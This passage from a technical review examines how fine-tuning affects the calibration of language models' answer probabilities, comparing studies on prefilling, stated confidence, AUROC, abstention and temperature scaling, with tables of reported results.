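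The absolute values are less reliable than the differences. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.066 here, more than ten times the figure in *Mind the Gap*. A small sample may partly explain the gap. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests they used only about 285 questions for most of the models.

They also found that a tuned model's confidence in an answer depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. They had each model judge proposed answers in the true/false format, placing the answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, the models were 16 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own. For GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, the difference was 8 points. The researchers tested all four options this way, so the models had not chosen most of the answers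 attributed to them, and the layout alone raised their confidence.

The space before an answer letter can change the measured calibration. Many models have one token for "B" and another for a space followed by "B". In *Mind the Gap*, the pretrained Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.074 using tokens without the space and 0.017 using tokens with it. A researcher who picked the wrong kind of token could wrongly conclude that the pretrained model is poorly calibrated.

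In tuned models, the first token may also be a poor guide to the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) found that the most likely letter often differs from the choice in the full written reply, and that it depends more on the prompt's format than the written choice does. For example, a model might assign a high probability to "A" because it is about to write "A possible answer could be C".

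One remedy is output prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The technique was first used to get around chat models' safety training. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then compared the probabilities of the option letters as usual.

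Without prefilling, a valid letter was the most likely first token on only 9.5% of MMLU questions for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and on none for Gemma 2 9B, whose most likely first token was always "The". With prefilling, the figure was 99% for both. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, judged by its most likely letter, rose from 34% to 72%. Without prefilling, the letter probabilities were evidently a very poor guide to the model's ability to answer the questions, even with all other tokens ignored.

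Calibration improved by much less. Cappelletti and colleagues report an adaptive calibration error, which resembles ECE but covers every option and puts the same number of predictions in each bin. On MMLU, prefilling changed this error as follows.

| Tuned model | Without prefilling | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.173 | 0.164 |
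| Phi-4 14B | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Part of Llama's gain may come from better accuracy, which rose by five percentage points. The study didn't include pretrained models, so it can't show how much of the gap between pretrained and tuned models was due to format.

*Mind the Gap* renormalized the probabilities over the answer letters, told the tuned models to answer with a letter only, and began their replies with "Answer:", which is a short prefill. With this setup, ECE rose after tuning from 0.005 to 0.038 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.005 to 0.120 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.017 to 0.204 for Gemma 3 4B. A good prompt thus leaves only a small calibration gap for some models, but for others most of the overconfidence appears to come from tuning.

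## Fifteen chat models that are miscalibrated but still informative

He et al. measured how far a tuned model's confidence exceeded its accuracy, but not whether the model was still more confident on the questions it got right. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. An October 2024 version of the paper covered 14 chat models. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 reached the same conclusions with 15 models, after dropping Llama 2 13B, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o and adding two Llama 3.1 models.

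### Questions, confidences and results

The questions came from five multiple-choice sets. Three of them, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, were also used by He and colleagues. The other two are ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and WinoGrande, which has sentences with a gap to fill with one of two names. The researchers sampled 6,000 questions from each set, or used all of them if there were fewer, and asked every model each question in two phrasings, without worked examples.

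Each model wrote a short reply, always choosing its most likely next token. Its confidence was the probability of the answer letter in that reply, taken over the whole vocabulary and not renormalized over the answer options. Renormalizing could only have raised the confidences, so if anything the results understate how overconfident the models were. It might also have improved the AUROC values, since *Know When You're Wrong* found that renormalized confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than raw probability did.

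The table gives averages over the five question sets and both phrasings. The calibration error is an ECE with ten bins of equal size.

| Chat model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Falcon 40B | 43.8% | 0.151 | 0.593 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.322 | 0.569 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 0.225 | 0.713 |
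| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.125 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.298 | 0.602 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.255 | 0.597 |
| Yi 6B | 53.0% | 0.195 | 0.666 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.115 | 0.638 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 |

Most of the models were overconfident, with confidences above 0.95 on groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. The calibration errors for the most confident models should be read with some caution. If GPT-4o had been completely certain of every answer, its calibration error would have been 0.134, less than the 0.167 in the table. Either it was underconfident on some answers, or so many of its confidences were identical that the bins couldn't be equal in size.

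### Testing whether wrong answers get lower confidence

Plaut and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether an AUROC differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The test compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one and counts how often the right answer's is higher. Dividing that count by the number of pairs gives the AUROC, so testing the count also tests the AUROC.

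The researchers ran 280 such tests, one for each combination of model, question set, phrasing and type of score (the probability or the largest raw logit). At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 of these would come out significant by chance if confidence were unrelated to correctness. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and rounded the result down from about 0.00018 to 0.0001.

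The three least accurate models, Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 7B, passed only 15 of their 30 tests on token probability. The other 12 models passed 117 of 120. This is strong evidence that confidence helps predict correctness in any chat model that is reasonably good at the task.

A model can pass even if its probabilities carry little information. With 6,000 questions, an AUROC of about 0.53 is enough. SOLAR 10.7B passed on WinoGrande in both phrasings with an average AUROC of 0.547, which would be of little use to anyone deciding which answers to check.

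WinoGrande had the lowest average AUROC of the five sets, at 0.579, against 0.666 to 0.719 for the others. Plaut and colleagues suspect its deliberately tricky sentences, since average accuracy was 59%, similar to that on other sets. But WinoGrande questions have only two options, so guessing gets 50% right. Many of the models were probably close to guessing, and a model that guesses has little basis for being more confident on some questions than others. Llama 3.1 70B, which got 78% right, had an AUROC of 0.758.

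### More accurate, but not better calibrated

Across the 15 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with AUROC and −0.07 with calibration error. The two correlations can differ because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, while calibration error depends on their values. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its confidence predicts correctness perfectly but is badly calibrated.

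The two Llama 2 models, for example, have the same calibration error, although the 70B model is 18 percentage points more accurate and has a much higher AUROC. If both were overconfident at every level, their average confidences were about 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger one, so confidence rose as much as accuracy and the gap between the two stayed the same. Between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error fell from 0.224 to 0.092, while accuracy and AUROC hardly changed. Meta evidently changed something that affected the level of confidence much more than the ranking of answers by confidence.

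Plaut and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, prediction of correctness will improve but calibration will not. The first expectation seems fairly well supported, but the second depends heavily on the two Falcon models. Falcon 7B has the lowest calibration error in the table because it was close to guessing and its confidence was low, so it is an example of a calibrated but uninformative predictor. Without the Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error becomes −0.56, meaning the more accurate of the remaining 13 models tended to be better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC falls only to 0.73. The finding of no correlation between accuracy and calibration error is therefore less secure than it looks, though thirteen models from a few families are too few to settle the matter.

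### Letting the models decline to answer

To find out whether the information was useful, the researchers let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost c points, where c was 1 or 2. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). A calibrated model should therefore abstain when its confidence is below 0.5 if c is 1, or below 0.67 if c is 2. An overconfident model needs a higher cutoff, and the researchers chose each model's cutoff using only 20 questions with known answers.

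With c at 2, abstaining raised the score of all 15 models. The table shows points per 100 questions for five of them.

| Chat model | Answering everything | With abstention | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −31.0 | −5.0 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | −24.4 | 10.3 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 27.9 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.5 | 52.0 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2% |

Mistral 7B's gain is less impressive than it looks, because declining every question would have scored 0. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC but gained little, partly because it made few mistakes and partly because its cutoff, chosen on 20 questions, was poor. With a cutoff chosen on half of all the questions, its score rose to 66.1. With c = 1, most gains were small, and two models didn't improve.

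The AUROC values may also make these gains seem closer to perfect error detection than they are. In a simulation, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85, which is slightly above GPT-4o's average here.

### Confidence stated in words

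*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the confidence that models state in their output with the probabilities they assign. It first checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 result also held for the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the log probabilities. The log probabilities also became less useful for choosing which questions to answer. The paper plots these results without printing the values.

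They then tested five chat models on questions without answer options, from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were available only for Llama-2-70B-Chat. For ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1 and Claude 2, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and estimated the model's probability for the most common answer as the share that agreed with it. They also used this method for Llama in the main comparison.

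For stated confidence, one prompt asked for a single guess and the probability that it was right. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. The table compares the ECE of sampled confidence with the ECE of stated confidence from the four-guess prompt.

| Chat model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
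|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by more than half. When the models gave a single guess, stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of 15, usually by a smaller margin. Considering alternatives seems to make the models less overconfident, as it does for people.

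Stated confidence wasn't always better than sampled confidence at picking out the right answers. Tian and colleagues measured this by calculating a model's accuracy on only the questions where it was most confident, then averaging over every possible share of the questions. On SciQ, four of the five models scored lower with stated confidence than with sampled confidence under the four-guess prompt. Llama's score fell from 0.707 with sampled confidence to 0.648 with stated confidence, even though its ECE improved from 0.266 to 0.105.

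The sampling method probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence, particularly for Claude. The researchers used Claude's default setting, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If one token has 70%, no other can appear. When all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is exactly 1, which no temperature can lower. A fitted temperature reduced ChatGPT's ECE on TruthfulQA only from 0.451 to 0.317, but this is weak evidence about whether a temperature would have corrected the token probabilities themselves.

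More recent comparisons are less favourable to stated confidence. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared it with token probability on medical exam questions. Depending on the model, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that whether stated or token confidence looks better depends on the prompt used when measuring token probability. They used Tian and colleagues' single-guess prompt on five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token confidence had an AUROC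 of 0.568 after the bare question but 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the prompt reversed which measure looked better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only clear-cut cases. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, even when it didn't ask for a confidence.

Stated confidence was worse calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.433 against about 0.31 for token confidence in either context. Kim and Kang's models are much smaller than GPT-4, so this doesn't refute the 2023 result, but it does show that the advantage of stated confidence doesn't extend to all tuned models.

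Only the developers can make this comparison for most of the strongest current models, because token probabilities aren't available to anyone else. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) scored only the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser.

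### What a surviving AUROC leaves open

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty without erasing it. An AUROC of 0.8 in a chat model rules out complete erasure, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the pretrained model's probabilities survive, because very different sets of probabilities can rank the same answers in the same order.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated pretrained model answers three equal-sized groups of true/false questions with confidences of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The table shows two ways tuning might change the confidences without changing any answers.

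| Fraction right | Pretrained | After sharpening | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

All three sets of confidences have an AUROC of 0.68. A temperature of 3 restores the sharpened model exactly. For the compressed model, the best temperature is about 3.1, which gives confidences of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78 that hardly distinguish the three groups. Correcting each level of confidence separately would recover the information, but a single temperature can't. Tuning might also have changed many of the model's answers, in which case its AUROC would describe a different set of mistakes.

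A chat model's AUROC also can't show how much information tuning destroyed, because that depends on the pretrained model's AUROC. GPT-4o's 0.842 could have fallen from 0.90 or risen from 0.80. Plaut and colleagues left out pretrained models because many of them wouldn't reliably reply in the right format, and they acknowledge that their experiments therefore don't measure the effect of tuning. They could have avoided most of the formatting problem by giving the models a few worked examples and reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly, as He and colleagues did. Kim and Kang's results suggest that a comparison of pretrained and tuned models would also need to be repeated with several prompts, since changing the instruction alone moved AUROC by almost 0.2.

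The Llama 2 70B comparison by Tian and colleagues does include the pretrained model, and it suggests some loss. However, their measure also falls when a model gets fewer questions right, so it can't distinguish lost knowledge from a poorer ordering of the answers.

Later training can also raise AUROC. Supervised fine-tuning in *Know When You're Wrong* raised the average AUROC of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 0.806 to 0.879. A chat model with a respectable AUROC may therefore still have lost a considerable amount during preference tuning, although the fine-tuning here may instead have taught the model something new.

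A low AUROC for a model's probabilities is also ambiguous, because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which may help predict correctness. In SOLAR 10.7B it evidently did, since the largest raw logit had an AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.597 for the probability.

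## Temperatures fitted to open models in 2025 and 2026

Plaut and colleagues showed that chat models keep some information about which answers are right, but they did not fit temperatures. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures to four open models using a few thousand labelled questions, and Luo and colleagues did so for more than a dozen models using pretrained models instead of labelled answers. In both papers, a single temperature removed much of the calibration error, though a later study of the four models Xiao and colleagues used reports rather different numbers for some of them.

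### Four tuned models before and after scaling

Xiao and colleagues chose Vicuna 7B, Olmo 2 7B, a Mistral 7B tuned with DPO, and Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by tuning Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They mixed questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and used 3,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They also tested the correction on 2,000 science questions from ARC-Challenge to see whether it worked on questions from another source. The table gives the ECE of the top option.

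| Tuned model | Mixed exams, before | Mixed exams, after | ARC, before | ARC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

On the mixed exams, the temperature removed more than half of the error for three models and about two-fifths for Llama. On ARC, the reduction ranged from nearly three-quarters for Vicuna to an eighth for Olmo.

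The Olmo result on ARC is fragile, however. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 14 bins instead of ten, Olmo's ECE before temperature scaling fell to 0.091 and its ECE after scaling fell to 0.027. Scaling helped Olmo the least of any model on ARC with ten bins, but the most with 14. Finer bins usually raise ECE slightly, so something other than the binning may have changed between the two runs.

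The researchers picked these four models because their calibration was notably poor. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B chat model, partly because it was already fairly well calibrated in their tests. Tulu starts from the same pretrained model, so the loss of calibration seems to depend heavily on the tuning recipe.

Finally, they chose T to minimize ECE directly, instead of log loss as is usual, so no other temperature should do much better on the ECE they report. Taken at face value, Llama's remaining ECE of 0.113 would then be good evidence that tuning had caused miscalibration that a temperature can't correct.

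### The same models with T fitted to log loss

It probably isn't. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, fitted T to the same four models by minimizing log loss on a mixture that also included ARC. It lists the fitted temperatures, which few papers do. It also fitted a second temperature to Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 general instructions with responses, and applied it to the exam questions.

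| Tuned model | ECE before | T from exams | ECE after | T from Alpaca | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

With T fitted to exam questions, Llama's ECE falls to 0.022, a fifth of its corrected value in the 2025 paper. A good temperature for Llama evidently existed, and the 2025 search either failed to find it or used a prompt that made the model harder to correct. The uncorrected values also differ a lot. Vicuna's ECE is 0.058 here and 0.142 in the earlier paper, while Mistral's is 0.335 here and 0.201 in the earlier paper. The questions aren't identical but come from much the same sources, so differences this large suggest that details of the set-up matter about as much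 as the choice of model.

The exam temperatures for Llama and Olmo are close to the 2.5 that Anthropic used in 2022, but Mistral's is far higher, at 6.44. Sharpening by that power would raise a confidence of 0.60 on a true/false question to 0.93. There is no standard temperature for tuned models, although fitting a separate one for each model worked well on this mixture.

Jin and colleagues conclude from the Alpaca results that temperatures depend on the dataset and transfer poorly. For Llama and Vicuna, the transferred temperature was below 1, which worsened the calibration of models that were already overconfident. This is a harsh test, because writing a response to an instruction has little in common with choosing the letter of a multiple-choice answer. It is unclear whether they fitted the temperature to the text of the responses or to multiple-choice questions made from them. For another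 method, they rejected such questions because the wrong options were too easy to rule out, and a model that gets nearly everything right will seem to need a low temperature.

Another reason the Alpaca result is weak evidence against sharpening is that Jin and colleagues fitted no temperatures to the pretrained models. The best T for those models may already have been much lower on Alpaca than on exams. This problem doesn't affect the widely varying temperatures for Llama-2-Chat, because He and colleagues measured the tuned model against the pretrained one.

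### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer response y_w to response y_l. A model that reflected their preferences would divide its probability between the two in the ratio 70 to 30. Tuned models tend to go further:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)+\pi(y_l|x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

In DPO, for example, if the data contain only one person's choice for this pair, the loss keeps falling as the model moves more probability to the chosen response, even past 0.7. Xiao and colleagues propose that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not the letter is right.

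The idea is plausible, but their experiments don't show the habit carrying over from preference pairs to answer letters. He and colleagues come closer with small DPO experiments, in which they changed only the training and saw confidence rise on unrelated questions. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their own appendix describes only SFT, so preference collapse can't explain its overconfidence.

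### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao and colleagues then ask when a tuned model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. They define a target model as the most accurate one with an ECE of zero, and call its accuracy the critical threshold. A model below the threshold is in the "calibratable regime", where it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the "non-calibratable regime", where perfect calibration is impossible because, by definition, no model more accurate than the target has an ECE of zero.

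They also show that if the target has accuracy a*, some model with accuracy a has probabilities that differ from the target's by an average distance of at most 2|a* − a|. That model's classwise ECE (the error averaged over the answer letters) can't exceed this distance. With a* at 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy has a classwise ECE of at most 0.10. The bound doesn't apply to every model with that accuracy, and a badly trained one can have a much higher classwise ECE.

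In principle, there needn't be a threshold below 100% accuracy. A model that is certain of every answer and always right has an ECE of zero. High accuracy doesn't prevent a low top-option ECE either, because replacing all of a model's confidences with its overall accuracy would make it low. The threshold must therefore describe what current networks and training methods can achieve while keeping probabilities informative. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on current technology and leave open how to find it. The two regimes usefully describe a trade-off they saw in training, but don't predict which models' calibration a temperature can fix.

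### Does fine-tuning on answers restore the old predictor?

Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning for the calibratable regime. It is a fairly ordinary round of SFT on the 3,000 calibration questions, with the loss computed only on the correct letter. Afterwards the ECE was between 0.024 and 0.065 on the mixed exams and between 0.023 and 0.069 on ARC. The method beat temperature scaling in six of the eight comparisons with ten bins and in five of the eight with 14 bins.

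This fine-tuning may restore good calibration, but it probably doesn't restore the pretrained model's predictions. The training target is an answer key, and the loss doesn't use the pretrained probabilities. The answers also changed, with accuracy rising by one to four percentage points on the mixed exams and from 52% to 62% for Vicuna on ARC. Some of that gain could be recovered ability, for instance if Vicuna had become poor at answering with a bare letter. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare the fine-tuned and pretrained models question by question. They write in the main text that the model learns knowledge of the subject, but in the appendix that it learns patterns rather than knowledge.

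A second version also computes the loss on the text of the question and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, finds the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. This version raised Llama's accuracy on the mixed exams from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90%. With the penalty alone, the model guessed, with an ECE of 0.0002 and an accuracy of 25%.

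The accuracy gains are hard to believe. They would mean that an 8B model trained on 3,000 questions scored higher on a mixture that includes MMLU and difficult medical questions than the pretrained GPT-4 did on MMLU alone (86.4%). On ARC, the penalized version gained less than two points. Overlap between the training and test questions would produce this pattern, although Xiao and colleagues don't discuss this. If there was overlap, the in-domain calibration results are also suspect, and the ARC results are more reliable.

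Fine-tuning on answers doesn't reliably calibrate a model either. When Jin and colleagues applied their version of calibration-aware fine-tuning to the same four models, all of them had an ECE of about 0.24 on the exam mixture afterward, which was worse than before for every model except Mistral. Accuracy rose by five to twelve points. Their learning rate was 20 times as high as in the original paper, which may have overtrained the models on the answers and made them overconfident. The same thing had happened when He and colleagues trained a small Llama to pick the right letter.

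### Calibrating during training without labels for the calibration step

Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, builds something like a temperature into fine-tuning. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset, then trains the model both to predict the training answers and to spread out its predictions on held-out questions, which need no labels. An adaptive weight keeps the second aim from undoing the first, since a model that only spread out its predictions would end up guessing.

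After training on Alpaca, CALM gave an ECE of 0.105 for Llama, 0.038 for Vicuna, 0.088 for Olmo and 0.082 for Mistral on the exam questions. These are lower than the ECEs from transferring a temperature fitted on Alpaca, except for Olmo. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, and ECE varied widely across three random seeds for two models. Llama's mean ECE was 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.085, and Mistral's was 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121. The researchers selected each model's training settings by lowest ECE, and the ECEs they list for the winning settings are the same as the test results, so the selection may have used the exam questions. That would make the method look better at transfer than it is.

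When both methods could use labelled exam questions, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models, often by a wide margin (0.022 against 0.175 for Llama). It also took less than a minute, compared with about two hours for CALM. On these results, someone with a few hundred labelled questions of the right kind has little reason to prefer retraining, unless they also want to change the answers.

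### Questions on which the two models disagree

Luo and colleagues match a tuned model's confidence to a pretrained model's, using only the questions on which the two give the same answer. Including questions on which they disagree would distort the fit.

Suppose a pretrained model answers 100 true/false questions with confidence 0.80 and is right on 80 of them. The tuned model answers with confidence 0.98. The two models give the same answer on 80 questions and are right on 72 of those. On the other 20, the tuned model gives the opposite answer and is right on 12, so its overall accuracy is 84%.

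On the 80 agreed questions, matching works as intended, with a T of 2.8 lowering the tuned model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.80. On the 20 disputed questions, the pretrained model gives the tuned model's answer a probability of only 0.20. No temperature can lower the tuned model's confidence that far, so the best T is infinite. Including these questions in the fit raises T to 5.2 and lowers the confidence to 0.68, which is 0.16 too low. Fitting only to the agreed questions gives 0.80, which is 0.04 too low.

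The tuned model's higher accuracy causes such gaps. The method assumes they are small compared with the harm the disputed questions would do.

The table compares this method with temperature scaling on labelled questions. For MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate T to each of the 57 subjects and averaged the results.

| Tuned model | Questions | ECE before | T from labels | T from a pretrained model |
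|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3 70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MedMCQA | 0.266 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | 0.212 | – | 0.070 |

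The unlabelled method does about as well as the labelled one. On MMLU, this is partly because each subject's validation set is small, which hurts the labelled method more. The same happened when He and colleagues had only five labels per task.

After temperature scaling, all the models tested on MMLU have an ECE between 0.08 and 0.10, whatever it was before. Most of this remaining error is probably noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.06 by chance on 250 questions in eight bins, and many subjects have fewer questions. Llama 3 70B's error is more than twice as high on MMLU as on MedMCQA, where Luo and colleagues didn't split the questions by subject. The MedMCQA figures are therefore the better guide to how much error remains after temperature scaling.

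Luo and colleagues list no fitted temperatures. They plot T for one model, Yi 1.5 9B, on two MMLU subjects, where it kept rising when they fitted it only to questions on which the paired models disagreed. They also don't report how often each pair disagreed, which matters because sharpening predicts no disagreements at all. *SupportCal* (2026), a follow-up, reports that disagreement was common among the models it tested.

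*SupportCal* also finds that including a moderate share of the disputed questions gives better calibration than excluding them all, though the benefit shrinks as the share approaches the full set. One likely reason is that models tend to agree on easier questions. A temperature fitted only to those can leave the tuned model overconfident on harder ones, and including a few disputed questions raises T. The paper's method weights a disputed question more heavily if the pretrained model gives some support to the tuned model's answer and if other reference models also support that answer.

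### The remaining error compared with the pretrained model's own

The relevant comparison for an ECE of 0.04 after scaling is the pretrained model's ECE, which is also above zero. On MedMCQA, Luo and colleagues report pretrained ECEs of 0.095 for Llama 3 8B, 0.070 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.044 for Gemma 3 12B.

Only Llama 3 8B can be compared directly with its own tuned versions. Luo and colleagues tested versions that other groups had tuned with SFT, with repeated rounds of DPO, and on instructions generated by a language model. Before scaling, their ECEs were 0.162, 0.233 and 0.170. After scaling, all three were close to 0.07, a little below the pretrained model's 0.095. Measured by ECE, then, a single temperature removed all the calibration error that tuning had added to these models. The pretrained model might also improve with its own temperature, but Luo and colleagues didn't fit one.

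They also tested the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic correctness check.

| Stages completed | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
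| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

The model was already substantially overconfident after SFT. DPO added about 0.10 to its ECE and RLVR added almost nothing, so preference tuning caused only part of the miscalibration.

The Brier scores are more useful than the ECEs here because a loss of information would also raise them. DPO raised the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.282, but after temperature scaling the SFT and DPO models have nearly the same score. If DPO had damaged information that scaling can't restore, the DPO model should still have scored worse, unless better answers made up for the loss. This is some of the best evidence that DPO mostly sharpened a model's exam predictions, though it covers one recipe and one dataset and compares DPO with the SFT model rather than the pretrained one.

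More flexible corrections did not lower the error below what a single temperature achieved. On MedMCQA with labelled data, vector scaling gave an ECE of 0.039 for Llama 3 70B and 0.046 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and matrix scaling gave 0.038 and 0.042. Both methods could have removed a consistent bias towards one answer letter, so such a bias can't have caused much of the miscalibration in these two models.

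OpenAI hasn't released the pretrained version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues matched GPT-4o's confidence to that of small open models. Its ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B, and to about 0.08 with Llama 3 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B. This method is useful for getting calibrated answers from a closed model, but it doesn't show how tuning affected GPT-4o, because the target was another model's uncertainty.

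The low ECEs on TruthfulQA are misleading. The models wrote their own answers and then judged whether they were correct, with the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. For Qwen 2.5 32B, scaling cut the ECE from 0.310 to 0.052. But the rescaled confidences, though calibrated, were close to useless: their log loss was 0.698 and their Brier score 0.252, while a constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.693 and 0.25. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the fitted temperature was much too low and left an ECE of 0.254. The method copies the pretrained model's confidence on questions where the two models agree, so it presumably fails when their shared answer reflects a misconception.

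### Using the pretrained model's confidence directly

If the pretrained model is better calibrated, it can score the tuned model's answers directly, without a fitted temperature. One version of *BaseCal* (2026) does this. The other trains a small layer to convert the tuned model's internal activations into ones like the pretrained model's, then computes a confidence from them. *BaseCal* was the best calibrated of the methods that use no labels in 29 of 30 comparisons. On MMLU and the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, it matched temperature scaling fitted on labelled data, but it did worse on the other datasets.

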